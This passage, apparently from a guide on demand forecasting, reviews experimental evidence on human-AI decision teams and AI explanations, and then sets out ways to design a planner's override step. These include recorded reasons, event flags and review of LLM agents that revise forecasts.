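Splitting the record too finely leaves too few forecasts in each group. Suppose the gap between the model's error and the planner's has a standard deviation of 60 units among forecasts of the same kind. The average gap over five forecasts has a standard error of 60/√5, or 27. The gap of 160 in bank-holiday weeks is too large to be chance, but a gap of 40 could easily be. Over 20 forecasts the standard error falls to 13, so a gap of 40 would be convincing. The company should merge small groups and show the number of forecasts behind each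 average.

Even when the model's error record is split by product type, it is still an average over past cases. If a planner hears that a rival is about to recall its best-selling kettle, the model's good record on kettles is no reason to leave the forecast unchanged.

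## Evidence from human-AI teams outside supply chains

Researchers have run many more experiments on explanations for other decisions, such as whether a hotel review is fake or a used car is overpriced. Usually a person sees an AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and makes the final decision, much as a planner does with a baseline forecast. How good the results look depends on what the researchers compare the human-AI team with.

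### Better than the person, or better than both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that gave people help from an equally accurate AI on different tasks. Two of the results were:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Change from person alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
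| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

People spotted fake reviews much better with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the task was identifying birds, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

A company that already has a baseline forecast needs to know whether planners' final figures are more accurate than the model's. Forecast value added measures this difference. The company learns little from the fact that planners forecast better with a model than without one.

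Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two as a team. They express the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person and the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.54 when the AI was better than the person, but when the person was better, the team outperformed that person alone by 0.46. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

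If so, a planner who forecasts garden furniture better than the model but kettles worse could improve the furniture forecasts and worsen the kettle forecasts. The pooled result doesn't prove this, because it compares different experiments rather than different products reviewed by one person.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier meta-analysis of human-AI teams for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. Across 420 papers, teams outperformed people working alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect size of 0.35.

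### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Neither average isolates the effect of explanations. To do that, researchers have to give everyone the same AI advice and explain it to only some of them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment that did this for a choice between two options. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but explaining them brought no specific improvement. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2022 meta-analysis. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, AI assistance improved performance, but explanations had no additional effect over predictions alone.

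The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues are less direct, because they compare experiments that included explanations with other experiments that didn't. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between them. In the 2026 analysis, teams outperformed people working alone by a larger margin when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in their tasks or participants, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. They mention the link only for the comparison with people alone, where teams can gain just by following a good AI more often.

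Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed an experiment to rule out that easy gain. They noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations had seemed to help, the AI alone was more accurate than the team, so they picked tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Each version of each task had about 100 participants.

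On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, they scored 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, they scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either.

The flat average combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on the AI less.

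The logic questions show how an explanation can persuade without informing. The researchers took explanations of the correct answers from a study guide and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style, so participants read a plausible argument whether or not the AI was right.

Bansal and colleagues also showed people the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence in the first was low. People then followed the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but overall accuracy did not clearly improve. People who distrust an answer still have to find a better one, and a planner who sees a wide prediction interval has the same difficulty.

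People seem less likely to outperform an AI when its explanations are designed to persuade them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. This analysis was exploratory, but it is evidence against trying to improve overrides by making explanations more persuasive.

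### Splitting the advice by data source

Showing people where an AI's sources conflict might help them find mistakes, even if explaining the whole answer doesn't. Mishra and colleagues tested this in their used-car experiment. All participants saw the AI's overall verdict on whether a price was reasonable. Half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical specifications alone.

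| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs and specifications agree** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Photographs and specifications disagree** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no sign that the advice was correct, but people who saw it followed the AI more and caught fewer of its mistakes. Disagreement had no effect, although the researchers had expected it to act as a warning.

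Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, and in other systems it may suggest that the advice is right. But here both verdicts came from the same language model, GPT-5.1, which could make the same mistake twice, so counting them as independent confirmation would be a form of correlation neglect. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than the others because they rest on only eight cars where the verdicts agreed and eight where they didn't.

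A planning screen could easily produce the same effect. Suppose it lists both the sales history and the promotion calendar as support for a forecast of 1,000 fans. If the model learned how promotions affect sales from that same history, the planner has less evidence than it appears.

### The verification argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help because they improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check whether the AI's answer is correct, and knowing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough for that.

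In Fok and Weld's clearest example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights the path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions take a long time to find but little time to check.

Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the review herself. If the highlights match her intuition, they reassure her, and if they don't, she can often explain the difference away.

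Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the team always beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, the team beat both only three times, and in those three cases teams had also beaten both when shown just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld developed their theory to explain these experiments and classified the explanations themselves, so new experiments would be a better test.

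### Cases where explanations seem to have helped

Senoner and colleagues report better performance in factory inspection in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). The verification argument would predict this gain, because the inspector has the product in front of her when she decides. If an explanation marks where the AI detected a fault, she can look there for a scratch. The gain alone does not prove that inspectors checked this way, because following an accurate AI more often would also improve performance. Checking, unlike following the AI more often, should lead inspectors to reject more of its false alarms and find more of the faults it misses.

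When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first confirm that the claim meets several legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and links its reasons to quotations and tables in the case files, so reviewers can check them. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant.

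Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone did not make. The table gives the accuracy for four of the seven requirements.

| What students had to check | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
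| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Whether the amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The gains were largest for the payment date, the balance and the address, which a reviewer might have to search dozens of pages to find but can confirm quickly from a quotation. This fits the verification argument. But the AI did much better than the students on these requirements, so the students could have gained much of the improvement by following it. Worledge and colleagues had no group that saw recommendations without citations, and they did not show that the team's small lead over the AI was more than chance.

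Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. Each team gave an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A team that chose a correct AI answer every time there was one, and otherwise got the question wrong, would have scored only 77.6%.

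Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. They did not vary the explanations at random, so the increase may have occurred because the AI cited clues more often on questions where its answer was better.

They also found that players favored explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question, but sound reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. People can therefore trust an answer because it has a citation, without checking the citation. Planners could likewise trust a forecast because it links to the promotion calendar, even if they never open the link.

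Besides letting people check an answer, an explanation may need to give them useful information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzes two earlier experiments on text. In one, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deception. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they contained almost no useful information that people lacked. The paper suggests first watching people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss. The override log could show what planners miss.

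### What a planner can check before the sales come in

No explanation can let a planner verify that customers will buy 1,000 fans next week. Fok and Weld consider verification impossible where an AI's errors are random, and much of the error in a demand forecast is random. But the forecast also depends on facts the planner can check when she makes her decision.

| The explanation states that the forecast | What she can check now | What she can't know yet |
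|---|---|---|
| Includes a promotion next week | Whether the marketing team still plans it for that week | How many customers will respond |
| Adds 200 fans for it, on top of 800 | Whether past promotions added about 200, and whether the parts sum to the forecast | Whether this promotion will do as well |
| Uses sales up to last Sunday | Whether those sales include a bulk order or a stockout | Whether sales will stay at that level |
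| Uses no data on competitors | Whether the input list confirms this, and whether a rival is really closing | How many of its customers will come |

These checks can prevent double counting, because planners can find out when they review a forecast whether the model has already included an event. The checks can also catch mistakes in the data, but they can't show whether a surprisingly high forecast for an ordinary week is wrong.

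Whether a check is worth making depends on how long it takes. Suppose the marketing team cancels 2% of its promotions without updating the model's data. Each time, the retailer orders 200 fans too many and loses £1,000, so a check that always catches the problem saves an average of £20 per promotion forecast. If a planner's time costs £30 an hour, spending 45 minutes finding the current plan costs £22.50, which is more than the check saves. With a link to the plan, the check takes a minute and costs 50p.

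Fok and Weld's argument needs one change for forecasting, where explanations have to describe the model accurately. They consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation matches the AI's real reasoning, because a path through a maze is right or wrong however the AI found it. But "this forecast includes 200 fans for the promotion" is a statement about the model. If it is false, a planner may correctly confirm that the promotion is going ahead and still not add the 200 fans, because the explanation says they are already included. The company has to make sure such statements are true before planners can use them as evidence.

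Successful checks could also make planners too confident. A forecast can have current data, a correct calendar and accurate arithmetic and still miss the effect of a rival's closure. If planners react to successful checks as the used-car participants reacted to agreement, they could be discouraged from using their own knowledge.

### How demand planning differs from these tasks

A planner can choose a number between the model's demand forecast and her own, whereas someone judging whether a review is fake has no middle answer to choose. But even with numerical answers, people working with an AI may still do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on house prices that Bansal and colleagues cite, people alone were off by an average of $331,000, the AI by $200,000 and people with the AI by $232,000.

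Planners also make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so they have a chance to learn. Over the trivia tournament, teams got better at picking the right answer when their two AI systems disagreed, from 27.1% of cases to 75.0%. But the players soon found out which answers were right. A planner waits days or weeks for sales figures, which reflect random variation as well as her mistakes. Quick feedback isn't always enough either. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations didn't help even though participants were told after every answer whether they were right.

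The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the subject helps people use AI advice well. People who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice in the used-car experiment, but skill at trivia did not predict how well teams used their AI systems. One strong team ignored too much good advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments with crowdworkers may understate how much AI helps professionals. That comparison concerns AI assistance in general, not explanations.

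The largest difference between these experiments and demand planning is that planners can have information the model lacks. The participants judging reviews, used cars and court files all worked from the same material as the AI, so their main task was to catch its mistakes. The poor results for explanations in these experiments are therefore weak evidence against explanations that show planners what the model has left out.

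Dividing the work could make better use of that knowledge. For example, a planner could estimate the size of a new customer's order and leave ordinary demand to the model. In the 2026 analysis, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better relative to people alone (p = 0.005) and relative to the better of the person or the AI alone (p = 0.031). These links are also exploratory. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and they showed no significant gain.

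## Setting up the override step

A company can build this division of work into the override step, so that the planner contributes what she knows about a particular event and the model handles ordinary demand. To keep the two apart, she answers five questions before she enters a number:

1. What do I know?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Is its effect already in this number?
4. How large was the effect in similar past cases?
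5. What would show me that I am wrong?

If she knows nothing new, or finds that the forecast already includes the effect, she leaves the forecast alone.

### An extra display

Suppose a model forecasts that a chain of shops will sell 400 blenders next week, 100 of them because of a promotion. On Monday, the chain's buyer emails the planner that every shop will put an extra blender display by the entrance.

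She therefore knows about a specific event in a specific week and has a source for it. If she only had a feeling that blenders were selling well, she would stop here. In an experiment by Goodwin (2000), forecasters became more accurate when they had to record a reason for each change, which supports asking for this information.

The planner checks the list of the model's inputs and finds the promotion calendar but nothing about displays. Checking the inputs has good experimental support, since telling people which feature an algorithm used cut their error by 25% in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

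The forecast breakdown shows 300 blenders for an ordinary week and 100 for the promotion. Those 100 could include part of the display's effect if earlier promotions also had displays, but she finds that none of this blender's did. If a quarter of them had, and the model had averaged over them all, the right figure would be about 471 instead of 500. There is little evidence for this third question. Feddersen's participants saw breakdowns but had no outside information to compare with them.

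Next she looks up six earlier displays at promotions of similar appliances. They added 15%, 20%, 22%, 25%, 30% and 38% to promoted sales, or 25% on average. She applies the average to all 400 blenders and enters 500. Applying it only to the 100 for the promotion would give 425, which is too low because the percentages refer to total promoted sales.

Planners can also use the six cases to judge how safe the override is. Raising the forecast from 400 to 500 reduces the error if demand exceeds 450, so the display has to add more than 12.5%, as all six did. But the average will be too high if the list leaves out displays that failed. Fildes and Goodwin recommend software that makes it easy to look up similar promotions. Experiments on promotions have found that forecasters stray from the average effect even when it is their best guide.

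Finally, she writes down what would change her mind. If the buyer cancels the display, she will go back to 400, and if only half of the shops set it up, she will enter 450. She makes a note to ask the buyer on Thursday, before the order goes out. Writing this down also makes it harder to explain away a miss later. No experiment supports asking this question. The only support is the general finding that people easily invent reasons for what sales have done.

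| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 400, including 100 for the promotion |
| New information | Extra display in every shop |
| Source | Buyer's email, Monday |
| Already in the forecast? | No data on displays, and none at this blender's past promotions |
| Similar cases | Six displays, +15% to +38%, average +25% |
| Final forecast | 500 |
| Change it if | The buyer cancels, or some shops have no display by Thursday |
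| Actual demand | To be added later |

Companies often think they already record the reasons for overrides. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% said they did, but none of the companies the two researchers observed did so effectively. The form for recording reasons has to be short, and software should fill in the model's forecast and the list of similar cases.

Nobody has tested the five questions together, and they take time. At two minutes per forecast, a retailer with 26,000 forecasts a week would need 867 hours a week to ask them about every forecast. If its four forecasters asked them only about the 8% they change, each would spend about 17 hours a week. The forecasters should therefore start from news about events and look up the forecasts it affects, instead of searching through the forecasts for something to change.

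### Making overrides slightly harder

In most forecasting software, the planner can type a new number over the model's. Goodwin tested three alternatives. One kept the statistical forecast unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it, another required a reason for the change, and the third asked for the size of the change instead of a new forecast. The first two improved accuracy, while the third was less successful.

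Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) found in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* that requiring forecasters to give a reason for a change reduced unnecessary changes without making beneficial ones less likely. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes. A good explanation of the model is supposed to have the same effect, but these forecasters made fewer unnecessary changes without one.

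Goodwin and colleagues then tested two stronger measures on 130 students in Sydney. Each student forecast a product's demand for 41 months, starting from a statistical forecast that left out promotions. Nine months had a promotion, and the students could see how much similar promotions had added. In seven other months, they read rumours or managers' hunches.

For one group, the software blocked changes below a limit of 31 units for steady products and 51 for erratic ones. A second group got a warning when they tried to change the forecast for a month without a promotion, and advice to consider a change when they left the forecast for a promotion month unchanged. They could ignore both messages. A third group had no restrictions or advice. The table shows the average percentage error, measured against underlying demand without random noise.

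| Type of month | Statistical forecast | Free override | Small changes banned | Warnings and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| Rumour | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| All months | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

Banning small changes made the forecasts worse because students entered larger ones instead. In rumour months, they did this after two-thirds of rejected changes, and 79% of those larger changes reduced accuracy. The ban also discouraged useful overrides. Students under the ban tried to change 65% of the forecasts for promotion months, compared with 76% in the group without restrictions.

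Warnings did less harm, but students overrode them more than 77% of the time. They also found the system with warnings less acceptable for companies than the one with the ban. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may resent a challenge to a decision they have already made, and that a terse warning has less influence than a colourful rumour. They propose giving the advice earlier and adding feedback on what happened when people ignored it. For example, the software could show a planner before she starts that 15 of her last 20 changes in ordinary weeks made the forecast worse.

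If the group without restrictions had kept its overrides in promotion months and accepted the statistical forecast in other months, its average error would have been 20.8%, lower than any figure in the bottom row. But that rule suits only a model that leaves out promotions. If the model already includes them, telling planners to adjust for every promotion would lead them to count its effect twice.

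### Asking only for what the model lacks

A planner who enters a complete forecast has to estimate ordinary demand as well as the effect of information she has that the algorithm doesn't use. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking her only how much the algorithm should adjust for that information, then using her answer as an input to the algorithm.

Suppose a planner's errors have a standard deviation of 40 units when she estimates ordinary demand and 30 units when she estimates the effect of a display, and the two errors are independent. If she gives a complete forecast, the algorithm can infer her estimate of the display's effect by subtracting its own figure for ordinary demand. But the result contains both of her errors, with a combined standard deviation of √(40² + 30²) = 50 units. If she gives only the display's effect, the standard deviation is 30 units.

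The advantage shrinks if most of her error comes from the private information. If her estimates of the display's effect had errors with a standard deviation of 100, the two figures would be 108 and 100. A perfectly consistent planner would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

This seems to conflict with the poor result of Goodwin's third method, which also asked for an adjustment. The difference may be that the question about private information limits what the planner can take into account, while a plain request for an adjustment lets her include a hunch about the trend.

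Breaking the information down can help too. In an experiment for her doctoral thesis, *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) had software help people split written information about demand into parts. They forecast better and made fewer and smaller changes. In the display example, the planner would estimate the effects of the display and, say, a rival's closure separately.

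### Letting an algorithm estimate the effect

The planner can also contribute without estimating an event's effect. The University of Arkansas' *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting* describes two methods that let an algorithm learn from her input. In Integrative Judgment Learning, she estimates the size of an event's effect, and the algorithm calculates how much weight to give her estimate. In Human-Guided Learning, she only reports that an event will happen, and the algorithm estimates its effect from earlier events.

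*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* found Human-Guided Learning more accurate than overriding the model's forecast directly, averaging it with the planner's, correcting planners' past biases with a formula, or using judgment to set up the model. Integrative Judgment Learning performed similarly but was less accurate in some circumstances.

*Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a US patent application based on this research, gives a formula for one version:

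forecast = *a* + *b*₁ × model's forecast + *b*₂ × flag + *b*₃ × last week's flag + *b*₄ × last week's sales.

The flag is 1 if the planner changed the forecast and 0 if she didn't. A fuller version of the model adds a term for how far the previous calculation was from recent sales. The algorithm learns the coefficients from the first 20 weeks of a product's history in one shop, then updates them every week. The inventors applied it to 1.9 million forecasts, about 30% of which planners had changed. After accounting for the other terms, sales were about 1.4 units higher when the flag was 1, so the planners' decisions to intervene contained some information about sales.

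This method can prevent double counting without an explanation. If a planner flags every promotion and the model already includes promotions correctly, the algorithm learns to add nothing for a flag. But the formula uses the same flag for expected increases and expected falls, and for different kinds of events. If displays add 100 units, customers' special orders add 20, and the two are equally common, the algorithm adds 60 for each. Separate flags would fix this, as long as each kind of event happens often enough for the algorithm to learn its effect. The planner still has to estimate the effect of a rare event herself, such as a rival's closure that happens once in five years.

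Before relying on a planner's overrides, a company can check whether she has information that the model lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes comparing cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish. Suppose 60 forecasts have nearly identical inputs, and the planner raised 20 of them. If demand in those 20 cases was clearly higher than in the other 40, she was using information that wasn't in the model's inputs.

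### Letting planners change the model

Planners at a company that Sroginis studied could also change the model, for instance by adding a variable for a special event. One change can improve the forecasts of many products at once. But planners used this option too often, and it worked less well than Sroginis expected. They identified important variables, but not consistently.

A variable for a single event can easily distort the forecast. If sales were 60 units above normal in the week of a street festival, a model with a variable for that week can attribute all 60 to the festival, even if 50 were random. It will then add 60 for the next festival. The company can let planners propose variables but have an analyst test them on weeks left out of the model's training data.

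Planners can also weaken a model by discarding data. Fildes and Goodwin found that some forecasters fitted statistical methods to only the last six months of sales, too short a period to contain a full seasonal cycle. At one company, forecasters ignored anything more than three years old because they believed trends had been different then, but there was no sign that they had tested this.

According to *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter, people in laboratory experiments were more likely to accept a forecast if they could choose the model from several alternatives. Planners may therefore be more willing to follow a model they have control over, even when their changes don't improve it.

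The table compares the main methods and what a planner needs to know about the model to use each one.

| Method | Evidence | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Mixed results in companies | Inputs, and the effects already in the forecast |
| Explicit request or reason | Better accuracy (Goodwin) | None, though an input list should lead to better reasons |
| Ban on small changes | Worse accuracy (Goodwin and colleagues) | None |
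| Warnings and advice | No clear gain in accuracy (Goodwin and colleagues) | None |
| Effect of private information only | Better than asking for a full forecast (*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*) | Inputs, but not the calculation |
| Event flag | Better than direct overrides (*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*) | None, apart from which events to flag |
| Changes to the model | Less effective than expected (Sroginis) | Inputs, and how the model estimates their effects |

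A sensible starting point is to keep the baseline unless the planner asks to change it, and to require a reason when she does. She can flag frequent events and use the five questions to estimate the effects of rare ones. Each part has some support, but the combination is untested.

### Language-model agents that revise forecasts

In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, researchers at the travel company Trip.com let a language model do much of the work of adjusting forecasts. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, produces the baseline. The language-model agent looks up holidays, past sales and notes on earlier forecasts, then edits a copy of the baseline. Software stops it from changing the original forecast or the sales history. The agent can only use a few operations, such as multiplying the forecasts for a range of dates or replacing the forecasts for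 individual days.

The agent has to record evidence and a confidence score for each change, and it is instructed to skip any event the baseline already captures. For New Year's Day 2026, for example, it found that sales on the previous New Year's Day had been about 60% of those on the next day, a normal working day. The baseline showed no clear drop for the holiday, so the agent multiplied the baseline for that day by 0.6.

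The researchers tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The table shows the average error over 126 days, in rescaled units. Prophet, the additive model from Feddersen's experiment, also used information on holidays. The errors for ordinary days can be calculated from the published averages.

| Days | Agent | TimesFM alone | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival (9 days) | 89 | 743 | 509 |
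| Three other holidays (11 days) | 81 | 406 | 206 |
| Ordinary days (106 days) | 205 | 204 | 153 |
| All days | 186 | 260 | 183 |

The agent corrected the holiday forecasts very well. Over the whole period, its average error in units was about the same as Prophet's, but its average percentage error was lower (18.9% versus 27.3%). On ordinary days it kept its baseline's errors, so a better baseline might have helped as much as better revisions. It also relied on the holiday calendar and the previous year's sales, which a forecasting model could use directly, so the test doesn't show that an agent can add knowledge that is hard to give to a model. The test covered a single route and involved no human reviewers.

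The system also writes notes on its past errors for later use. In a three-week trial, these notes raised the percentage error in the second week, from 12.4% to 13.2%, and lowered it in the third, from 8.0% to 5.2%. Two weeks are too few to tell whether the notes help.

A planner who reviews an agent's work needs to see the original forecast, each change separately and the evidence for it. In a shorter test, the agent replaced the forecasts for the nine days of Spring Festival 2026 with sales from the same holiday in 2025, but the 2025 dates in its log cover only eight days. To ask where the ninth figure came from, a reviewer needs to see both sets of dates, not just "Spring Festival, confidence 0.8".

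The planner also needs to know what the confidence score means. For agents assigned to a single event, the instructions set it at 0.9 if two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one strong piece, 0.5 for weak evidence and 0.3 for a user's instruction alone. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of such changes improve the forecast, so the software should show how often they have.

The low score for a user's instruction helps protect against hunches, but private information will often reach the agent as an instruction too. If the planner tells the agent about the blender display, the agent should treat the buyer's email as evidence, not as a bare request for a higher number.

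Agents can also read patterns into noise, as people do. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, average demand fell from 116 over three periods to 79 over the next three, and one agent's explanation suggested that an earlier spike was cooling. In another case, where demand really had shifted from 100 to 200, the agent described a first reading of 273 as possibly an outlier or a new level, and later raised its forecast to 220. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a reviewer needs to see how much demand normally varies. If demand in each period has a standard deviation of 35, the difference between two three-period averages has a standard error of about 29, so a fall of 37 could easily be chance.

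### Signs that the step is failing

Problems can show up in the override log before there are enough results to measure accuracy well. The responses below follow from the evidence on each problem, but most have not been tested directly in a company.

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many small changes | Planners are reacting to noise or showing that they are doing their job | Require an explicit request and a reason, but don't ban small changes |
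| Many changes just above a minimum size | Planners are getting round a limit | Remove the limit and check the reasons instead |
| Identical reasons | The categories are too broad, or the same event keeps recurring | Ask for a source, and consider adding the event to the model |
| Repeated upward changes | Optimism, sales pressure, a hidden safety margin or a model that forecasts too low | Compare the increases with actual demand |
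| Changes that follow last week's error | Planners expect random errors to continue | Show how often errors persist |
| Most changes come early in review meetings | People get tired, or feel they have done enough | Start with the most important products |
| Planners dismiss nearly every warning | The warnings come too late or give no evidence | Show advice earlier, with the planner's own record |
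| No changes before known events | News is not reaching planners, or they trust the model too much | Review a sample of past events that nobody adjusted for |

Repeated reasons can be useful. If planners enter "extra display" 40 times in a year, the company probably has enough cases to add displays to the model. Once it does, it has to tell planners that the model now covers displays and remove the old adjustment from the list of similar cases. If the repeated reason is "strong market", the company should ask who said so and what they had seen.

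Repeated upward changes need more investigation, because promotions and new orders do raise demand. Suppose a planner raised 20 forecasts by an average of 50 units, and demand exceeded the model's forecasts by an average of 15. Her increases were then 35 units too large on average. If demand had exceeded the model's forecasts by an average of 50, her increases would have been right on average, and the company should find out why the model's forecasts were too low.

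Where the excess occurs can point to the cause. If it is largest for products with high service targets, the planner may be adding safety stock, in which case she needs a separate field for it. If it appears mainly after meetings with the sales team, the cause may be the stakeholder pressure that *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes. The company can then change any bonus that rewards high forecasts and ask the sales team to name the customers behind each increase.
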